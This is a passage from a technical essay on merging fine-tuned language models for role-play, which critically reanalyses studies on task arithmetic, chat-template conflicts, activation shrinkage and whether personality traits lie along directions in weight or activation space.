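The study also reports that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models. With twelve parents, it led by 0.82 points on Llama 3.2 3B, 1.72 on Qwen3 4B and 1.49 on Qwen3 8B, but trailed by 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B. These leads are doubtful because the scores given for the best fine-tunes conflict with other data in the study. For Qwen3 4B, the best fine-tune is listed at 54.5, yet a quarter of the fine-tunes reportedly beat the base model's 55.3, so the true lead can be at most about 0.9 points. The same check reduces Qwen3 8B's lead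 to at most about 0.7.

More elaborate methods did worse or gained little. Three of them decompose a delta into directions, each with its own strength. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each parent and makes them orthogonal across parents. Iso-C gives all directions of the combined delta equal strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weak directions and can follow either task arithmetic or TIES. The table gives the average change from the base model in percentage points.

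| Method | Two parents | Twelve parents |
|---|---|---|
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |

TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the models several times further from the base than the other methods did. The researchers suspect this took the models out of the base model's loss basin. TIES became less accurate as its scaling factor rose, probably because it discards the small and conflicting entries that would otherwise cancel. It did best when it kept either very few or nearly all of the entries, and worst in between. Role-play makers who keep 40 or 70 percent of the entries may therefore be losing accuracy, though this result applies directly only to TIES.

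Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether conflict between parents causes a collapse. They evaluated 22 merges and counted one as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 100 or its average score was more than 10 points below the base. Seven collapsed, and the other fifteen stayed within about a point of the base or beat it. The researchers' warning score uses the variance of the deltas across parents, averaged over the merged weights:

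score = c · √(variance / K)

Here K is the number of parents and c is the factor that multiplies their average delta. The score exceeded its threshold for five of the seven collapsed merges and none of the others. It also correctly predicted 12 of 14 outcomes in advance. But the overall size of the deltas, ignoring disagreement, separated collapsed merges from harmless ones in all 22 cases. Sign conflict was misleading, since a randomly chosen collapsed merge had more of it than a randomly chosen harmless one only a quarter of the time.

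In another experiment, the same researchers merged two to eight fine-tunes trained in the same way. The share of disagreement from opposite signs rose from 0.34 to 0.70, yet the plainly averaged model always scored within a point of the base model. Interference between averaged parents is therefore more likely to make a blend bland than incoherent. The blend would write fluently, much like its base model, but with little of any parent's manner.

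### Conflicting chat formats

The chat template of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reproduced in the forum thread *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*, puts the speaker's role before each message and an end-of-turn marker after it. ChatML, another common format, uses different markers. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker that the software recognizes.

Suppose parent A learned the Llama marker and parent B learned the ChatML marker. At the end of a reply, each parent scores every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging the weights of closely related models roughly averages these scores.

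| Next token | Score from A | Score from B | Average score | Probability in A | Probability in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's end marker | 6 | 0 | 3 | 98% | 42% |
| B's end marker | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.2% | 42% |
| A word that continues the text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 16% |

If the software recognizes only A's marker, the blend stops correctly 42 percent of the time. When the blend produces B's marker instead, generation continues into the user's turn, which comes next in a ChatML conversation. Many programs hide the markers, but the word "user" is ordinary text, so it appears at the end of the reply. Recognizing both markers would raise correct stops to 84 percent. The blend would still run on 16 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for either parent, because averaging has made both markers less likely.

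In *Token leak*, Varkoyote reports that a community merge ended its first reply with "user" and later attempts with "assistant" or Varkoyote's own name. The merge's maker blamed the tokenizer setting, which had taken the vocabulary from one parent, Mag-Mell, instead of combining the parents' vocabularies.

The mergekit documentation, *Tools for merging pre-trained large language models*, lists three options for the merged model's vocabulary. "Union", the default, combines the tokens of all parents, "base" uses the base model's vocabulary, and the third option uses the vocabulary of a model the maker names. For any token, the maker can choose which model supplies its embedding (the vector that represents it) and can force all the parents to use that embedding.

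These options matter because a model stores each token's vector in a numbered row. Suppose two fine-tuners each added a token to the same vocabulary as number 32,000, but one token marks the end of a text and the other is padding. Averaging row 32,000 would mix two unrelated vectors. According to its GitHub description, mergekit avoids this by matching each parent's vocabulary to that of the output model.

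A union keeps both end markers in the vocabulary, but it doesn't train the merged layers to produce them at the right time. It can also give an end marker a new number, and the software won't stop at that marker if the generation settings still list the old number. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* explains that the standard generation function uses those settings and ignores the end marker named in the tokenizer. The settings can list more than one stopping token (Llama 3 instruct models list three, Mistral models one), so a maker can add a second parent's marker without merging again.

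Similar faults can occur without any merging. A user reports in *tokenize ChatML format* that a model's vocabulary splits the end marker into seven tokens, and that the model sometimes garbles it. If the model gets each token right 98 percent of the time, it gets all seven right only 87 percent of the time. ProjectXMP reports in *‹|im_end|› token at the end of every message* that a model printed its end marker after every reply even though the software was using the matching template.

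Conflicts between the parent models' chat formats usually leave the text of a reply intact. If a blend writes sensibly until its turn should end, the end-of-turn markers are a more likely cause of the problem than the merge weights. The maker can check by trying each parent's chat template and seeing which end markers the blend produces most often.

### Activations that shrink

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. Averaging two models' weights can make these numbers smaller. Suppose matching neurons in the two parents produce signals with the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r. If the neurons receive the same inputs, the standard deviation of the averaged neuron follows the same formula as the length of two averaged deltas:

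s · √((1 + r)/2)

For unrelated neurons, r is 0 and the signal shrinks to 0.71s. In a network that doesn't rescale its signals, this loss can accumulate, leaving only about 3 percent of the signal after ten such layers. The outputs would then depend less on the input, and a language model's choice of words would become more random.

One repair is to run the parents and the blend on the same sample texts and record each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The maker then adjusts the blend's signal z to match the average of its parents:

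z′ = (z − μ) · (σ_A + σ_B)/(2σ) + (μ_A + μ_B)/2

The correction has to be made one layer at a time, because each change alters the inputs to the next layer. It can be built into the weights and biases (constants added to the signals), so it doesn't slow the finished model. Some image networks store such averages for normalization, and recomputing them after the merge has a similar effect. Rescaling can't recover a signal that averaging has removed completely, as in the earlier example where swapped neurons made the merged network always output zero.

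Closely related language models should need this repair little. If fine-tuning changes each neuron's signal by an independent amount 5 percent as large as the original, r is 0.9975 and averaging shrinks the signal by about 0.06 percent. With changes of 50 percent, the signal still shrinks by only about 5 percent. Models such as Llama also normalize the residual stream as it enters each attention and feed-forward block. This corrects any uniform shrinkage of the stream, but not an imbalance between the stream and the layer output added to it.

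Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's blends had normal perplexity, which also suggests that any shrinkage in them was harmless. Shrinkage could matter more when the merged models are less closely related, such as the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5. Comparing the activations of that merge with those of its parents on the same text would show whether shrinkage contributed to its collapse.

### What short tests miss

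A multiple-choice test can miss serious damage because the model only has to rate answers that someone else wrote. Lee and colleagues tried a version of PRISM that removed small entries but left the others at full size. Compared with normal PRISM, it scored an average of 1.4 points lower on five multiple-choice tests, 19.2 points lower on school mathematics and up to 28.6 points lower on programming. A model has more chances to make errors when it writes its own answers. If it avoids a serious mistake on 99.9 percent of tokens, only 61 percent of its 500-token replies will be free of serious mistakes.

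The prompt format can also hide damage. With a merge weight of 0.25 per parent, the mathematics and coding merge solved 13.4 percent of programming problems when prompted to continue a piece of code. With a ChatML prompt, it solved none, although the base model solved 62.8 percent. The two tests also extracted and checked the code differently, so the template may not explain the whole gap. The large study of public fine-tunes ran all 16 of its benchmarks without chat templates, so its results would not reveal a blend that can't end its turn.

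Rare faults are much easier to notice in long role-play sessions. If a blend runs past the end of its turn in 2 percent of replies, a tester who reads five replies has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Over 50 replies, the chance is 64 percent. The faulty text also stays in the conversation, where the model may copy it. Repetition can build up in the same way, and ChuckMcSneed noticed some in both miqu layer stacks.

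Personality may also fade over a long session. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that personalities set by a prompt become inconsistent in long contexts. Merging could have an advantage here, since the changed weights affect every reply. But the study's interviews and writing samples were short, so the results don't show whether a merged personality lasts longer than a prompted one.

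## Does character lie along directions in weight space?

The idea that a model's character lies along directions in weight space combines four claims:

1. Adding a delta to a model changes a trait.
2. The change grows gradually with the merge weight.
3. One trait can change without the others.
4. The delta contains the trait.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. A delta that reliably makes a model more outgoing might also make it kinder. It might work by bringing out an outgoing manner that the model had already learned in pretraining, much as a prompt does.

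The interviews with the ten Big Five deltas are good evidence that deltas change traits, and do so gradually. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, got similar results with adapters they trained by a different method. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of their ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other. They also found that damage became much more likely once the merge weights of five adapters totalled about 2, the same limit Sun and colleagues reported.

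### The linear approximation

Task arithmetic would work perfectly if a model's behaviour changed in a straight line with its weights. Let s(θ) be a trait score, such as extraversion, for a model with weights θ. For a small enough change,

s(θ_base + λτ) ≈ s(θ_base) + λ(g · τ)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes with each weight, and g · τ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and the delta τ. If the approximation holds, doubling the merge weight doubles the effect, reversing its sign reverses the effect, and adding two deltas adds their effects.

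Under the formula, adding the extraversion delta also changes agreeableness unless the delta is at right angles to the gradient for agreeableness, so the traits aren't necessarily separable. Any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance, but only experiments can show whether real deltas are short enough. Subtracting a delta is a good test because, if they are, it should have exactly the opposite effect of adding it.

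### Subtracting a personality

Sun and colleagues subtracted each of their ten deltas from the instruct model, using a merge weight of −1. The table shows the interview scores for each delta's target trait.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait delta subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
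| Low-trait delta subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the high-trait deltas lowered the scores, as expected. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting the low-trait deltas raised them, but in their table all five scores are below the original model's. Openness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 3.44. Perhaps they meant that the scores were higher than after subtracting the high-trait deltas, which is true of all five.

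They also report that the models sometimes answered the interview with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". GPT-4o gave a score of 1 for "not at all", so such disclaimers could lead to low scores on every trait. That would explain why even the neuroticism score fell after the researchers subtracted low neuroticism, which should have raised it.

### What opposite deltas have in common

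Sun and colleagues blame a component that all the deltas share. They found cosines above 0.3 across the ten deltas, whereas two random vectors with the same eight billion entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained on the same task with different random seeds, each covering about 14 million weights. Deltas for opposite personalities can thus be almost as similar as two adapters for the same task, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

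A simple calculation, which Sun and colleagues don't make, shows how a shared component would affect subtraction. Write the two deltas for one trait as

τ_high = c + t and τ_low = c − t

where c is the average of the two and t is half their difference. If training on dialogue changes both models in the same way, that change goes into c, while the trait goes into t. When the two deltas are equally long, c and t are at right angles, and

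cosine of the two deltas = (‖c‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖²)

At a cosine of 0.3, c accounts for 65 percent of each delta's squared length and t for the other 35 percent. Sun and colleagues report 0.3 as the lower limit, so c's share could be larger.

Part of c may be random, because every training run also makes changes that another run would not repeat, and these are split evenly between c and t. If these changes were as large as the differences between seeds in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, shared training would make up about 36 percent of the delta's squared length and the trait only 6 percent. The trait could therefore be a small part of a delta named after it, though these percentages are only an illustration.

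Subtraction then gives

θ_base − τ_high = θ_base − c − t

θ_base − τ_low = θ_base − c + t

Subtracting the low-trait delta adds t, as intended, but also removes c. If c includes training to converse like a person, removing it could produce the disclaimers.

The scores also provide a check on the linear approximation. If it held, c and t would each change a score by a fixed amount, which could be calculated from either the models with deltas added or those with deltas subtracted. For openness, adding the deltas gave scores of 5.00 and 2.06. Their average is 0.71 below the original model's score, so the effect of c would be −0.71. The effect of t would be half the gap between them, or 1.47. The table repeats this calculation for every trait.

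| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of c, from adding | −0.71 | −0.20 | +0.42 | −1.23 | +0.72 |
| Effect of c, from subtracting | +1.38 | +0.66 | +0.75 | +1.14 | +1.05 |
| Effect of t, from adding | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| Effect of t, from subtracting | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The two estimates for c have opposite signs for three of the five traits, and t has roughly two to six times as much effect in the models with deltas added. The linear approximation therefore fails between merge weights of −1 and 1, even though scores rise smoothly when someone only adds a delta. Part of the mismatch comes from the limits of the scale, since openness can't rise above 5. But removing c probably also makes the model less likely to play a person, so t has less of a character to change.

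Subtracting one delta from the other avoids the problem, because τ_high − τ_low = 2t. Wang and colleagues built their style differences this way. For the Big Five deltas, adding or subtracting t alone should raise or lower a trait without adding the effects of the shared training. Sun and colleagues did not report testing this, though it would need only the ten models they had already trained.

### Training against the opposite

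Baines and colleagues reduced the shared component during training instead. A teacher model wrote one reply with the desired trait and another with the opposite trait. Training then made the first reply more likely and the second less likely, so it did little to reinforce whatever the two replies had in common.

Each of their high-trait adapters had a negative cosine with the matching low-trait adapter. By the formula above, c then accounts for less than half of the squared length, if the adapters are equally long. Reversing an adapter also worked much better. Gemma-3-27B-IT's responses become increasingly frustrated when it works on impossible puzzles, and a reversed high-neuroticism adapter reduced this about as well as the low-neuroticism adapter did. Whether a delta works in reverse therefore seems to depend on its training. Community role-play models rarely come with a counterpart trained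 to have the opposite personality, so subtracting one may remove far more than its manner.

The training still had side effects. Baines and colleagues made a control adapter by instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter changed how often the model apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

They also looked for a shared component with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and least. The direction of least variation separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. Shifting the adapters along it, in the hope of improving them, made them lose their traits. Ten equally long adapters at right angles to one another would produce the same separation even with nothing in common, and the direction would be their average. The traits may therefore depend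 on the shared training, or the shift may just have removed part of each trait.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unfinished and unreviewed draft, isolates a shared component more convincingly. It describes adapters for 134 personality adjectives, trained on Qwen3.5-4B in two stages. After the first stage, which used contrasting replies, adapters for opposite adjectives had an average cosine of −0.08. The second stage trained the model to imitate transcripts of itself reflecting and talking in character, and the changes from this stage had a cosine of +0.12 between opposites. One direction common to all these changes accounted for 15 percent of their squared length.

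Adding that direction to the original model changed who seemed to be speaking. A reply that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" now began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The share of first-person answers in character rose from 0 to 46 percent. This looks like the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found, where subtraction produced disclaimers. The agreement is encouraging, but the new evidence comes from one small model and an unreviewed source.

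A shared component of this kind may be useful in itself to someone making a role-play model. Much of what people notice after adding a character delta could be the model's tendency to speak in character, whichever character it is.

### Can traits change separately?

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, proposed a different condition for task arithmetic, which they called weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be a model's output for input x. Two deltas are disentangled if

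f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁) for inputs from task 1

f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ_base + λ₂τ₂) for inputs from task 2

and if the output for all other inputs stays the same as the base model's. For example, a delta for reading handwritten digits should not affect how the model recognizes cars. The output may follow a curve as each merge weight rises, so disentanglement doesn't require the linear approximation. In their experiments on models that match images with text, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues traced the property to pretraining. They could strengthen it by fine-tuning a linearized version of the model, one whose output does change in a straight line with its weights.

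Personality traits don't fit this definition well, because they don't have separate inputs. A reply to a greeting can show extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism at once. The definition works better for a trait and an unrelated task. When Sun and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to the original model and their personality fine-tunes, they found no significant differences between the models' internal activations. The deltas had little effect on mathematics, but each could still affect the other traits.

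One could adapt the definition to ask whether each trait's score depends only on the merge weight of its own delta. Baines and colleagues combined a low-conscientiousness adapter with a high-extraversion one, and both traits scored close to what each adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. In the draft on 134 adjectives, mixtures of five trait directions typically differed from the sum of their separate effects by 53 percent of that sum, which was 2.5 times the noise in the judge's ratings. Merging can therefore control two chosen traits fairly well and still change the rest of the personality in ways that can't be predicted from the merge recipe.

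### Directions in activations

Many claims about "personality directions" concern activations rather than weights. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, find such a direction in three steps:

1. Write prompts that make the model show a trait, such as flattery, and prompts that make it do the opposite.
2. Record the model's activations during both kinds of reply.
3. Subtract one average from the other.

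The result, v, is a persona vector. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of it to the activations at some layer while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Chen and colleagues used steering to make models flatter users, invent facts or talk about unethical acts. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning reduced the trait, but also lowered the model's general ability.

For Llama 3 8B, a persona vector has 4,096 numbers, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, while a delta has about eight billion. Steering adds the same vector whatever the user has written. A delta changes the calculations inside the layers, so its effect depends on the input. It could, for instance, make a character nervous only when someone mentions her father.

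Many different deltas can probably produce the same shift in activations. In the draft on 134 adjectives, 40 of the adapters were retrained on the same data from another random start. The average cosine between the two versions of each adapter was 0.018, because each set of adapters could change the weights only within its own small, randomly chosen subspace. Each retrained adapter was still closer to its own original than to any of the other 133, and the similarities among the traits were nearly identical in both sets. A trait can therefore have a consistent place among other traits without having one fixed direction in weight space, and a low cosine between two role-play deltas doesn't show that the models write differently.

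Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, turn a direction in activations into a change in the weights. They compare activations with and without a prompt for a style, such as poetic or sad, and scale the average difference to length 1. They then edit each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W ± α r rᵀW

Here r is the style direction, and rᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along it. With a plus sign and α = 1.2, the edit makes that part 2.2 times as large. With a minus sign and α = 1, it removes that part, which is how many abliterated models are made. The change in the weights is a delta like any other, so a merge can include it.

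Steering adds a fixed amount of a style, while this edit multiplies each layer's existing output. If a layer was pushing the text away from poetry, the edit with a plus sign strengthens that push.

After the edit, GPT-4 judged that 95 percent of replies from a version of Llama 3 8B followed the intended style, averaged over eight styles. Prompting reached 99 percent in Xu and Sheng's table, although they call the edit substantially better. The edit also lowered the quality rating from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.62 for prompting. It did better than prompting on mixed styles, where two combinations, including pessimistic and poetic, reached 95 and 92 percent, compared with 75 percent for a prompt.

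The strength of the edit, α, was difficult to set. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, but at 1.0 only 45 percent of replies followed the style and the quality rating fell to 5.23. The drop in quality is hard to explain, because a weaker edit should preserve more of the original quality. It is also a reason not to assume that the effect of every direction changes smoothly with α.

In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2026) blend several persona vectors and use the result to steer one model, without merging any weights. They report higher scores on creativity tests than from prompting one model or having several models work together. Higher creativity scores don't show, though, that each persona can still be recognized in the text.

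### Orthogonal directions still interact

If traits overlap because their directions overlap, making the directions orthogonal should separate the traits. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried this with activation directions for the Big Five in two instruct models. They steered each trait up and down, had a language model rate the interviews from 1 to 5, and recorded how much the ratings differed between the two settings for the intended trait and for the most affected other trait. The table gives the average absolute differences across the five traits.

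| Model and directions | Change in the intended trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama, orthogonal | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Mistral, original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Mistral, orthogonal | 2.34 | 2.24 |

With the original directions, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended change. Making the directions orthogonal reduced it by only about 7 percent in Llama and 15 percent in Mistral. Bhandari and colleagues also report less fluent text than in their earlier study with the original directions.

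Two traits can't always be controlled independently by moving along orthogonal directions. Suppose, for example, that a model's state consists of two numbers, x and y. Its extraversion score is x, and its agreeableness score is 0.6x + 0.8y. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but moving one unit along the first raises extraversion by 1 and agreeableness by 0.6. Changing extraversion alone requires moving along (0.8, −0.6), which isn't orthogonal to (0, 1). Independent control depends on how the model turns its internal state into behaviour as well as on the angles between the directions.

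Sun and colleagues suggest constructing orthogonal personality deltas to reduce interference, but by the same reasoning, these could still affect one another's traits. Some of the overlap may also come from the ratings. A judge may reasonably rate a lively, friendly answer higher on both extraversion and agreeableness, which aren't fully independent in people either.

Other methods may separate traits more successfully. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) finds the directions one at a time, accounting for how the earlier ones have already shifted the activations. It reports precise control of all five traits at once. This result may differ from that of Bhandari and colleagues because the method does more than rotate existing directions.

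Some traits hardly respond to steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two open models. In one model, steering toward a trait raised the score for exaggeration by 42 points and for impoliteness by 41, but the score for respectfulness fell by 1.6. The model was already respectful by default, so there was little room for an increase.

### Does the delta contain the trait?

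Even a delta that controls a trait perfectly might not contain it. Suppose a base model has learned from novels to write both calm and anxious narrators, and an internal number g sets the mixture:

output = (1 − g) · calm + g · anxious

A delta that raises g from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the text anxious. Scaling the delta gives a smooth range of moods, and subtracting it from the edited model restores the calm narrator. But the delta changes only one number, and all the knowledge of how an anxious person talks is in the base model. Successful steering therefore shows that a delta is enough to bring out a trait, but not that the trait is stored in it.

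Sun and colleagues favour this reading. They gave the original model a prompt describing a personality and compared its activations with those of a model fine-tuned for the same personality. On the interview questions, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.90 in every layer. They conclude that the original model already represents the Big Five and that the deltas highlight the relevant features.

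A cosine above 0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large component that both models share can hide the difference between them. Suppose the original model's activations are (10, 0, 0), a prompt changes them to (10, 3, 0) and fine-tuning changes them to (10, 0, 3). The last two have a cosine of 0.92, although the prompt and the fine-tuning moved the activations in perpendicular directions. A better test would be to subtract the original activations before computing the cosine, then compare the result with those for mismatched traits.

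In the draft on 134 adjectives, the shifts from prompting and from training had, after subtraction, an average cosine of 0.60 for the same trait and 0.34 for different traits. The shifts were also about the same size. Training therefore appears to use much of what a prompt uses, but not in exactly the same way. The draft used the same character descriptions for the prompts and for generating the training data, which may have made the shifts more alike.

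Other results also support the view that deltas select traits the base model already represents. Chen and colleagues found that personality changes from fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the persona vectors. When they added a persona vector during training, the model acquired less of the trait from the same data, presumably because its weights no longer had to change to produce that shift. Baines and colleagues still got strong effects after reducing their adapters from rank 64 to rank 1. A rank-1 adapter can change the output of each matrix it modifies along only one direction, which leaves little room to encode a detailed personality.

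*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) shows that researchers can at least identify a trait from a delta. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that seems unrelated to it. The researchers took each of 12,688 English words, found the direction that represents it in the base model, and measured how much of the student's delta pointed along that direction. The hidden trait ranked at or near the top for all 30 students tested. This result fits either interpretation, because the delta clearly carries information about the trait, but the method needs the base model's representation of the word to extract it.

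The selection account also has limits. If deltas only chose among existing traits, an activation direction for the same trait should work as well as a delta, but *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that Big Five directions were better for detecting personality than for changing it. Their effect depended strongly on context, and explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode them. Poorly chosen directions could explain these results, since each was an average over many questions and characters.

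A role-play character also has a life story as well as a temperament. The pretraining text probably includes thousands of gloomy narrators, so a delta may only need to select a gloomy style that the base model has already learned. If the character appears nowhere in that text, the facts of its invented childhood have to come from the delta or the prompt. The delta could therefore contain the character's life story but little of its mood.

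Researchers could test this by training adapters of increasing rank on a familiar trait such as pessimism, an invented manner with arbitrary rules, and an invented life story. If a rank-1 adapter can produce the familiar trait but the other two need much higher ranks, the base model is supplying most of the personality. If all three need about the same rank, the delta probably contains more of the trait than it would under the selection account.
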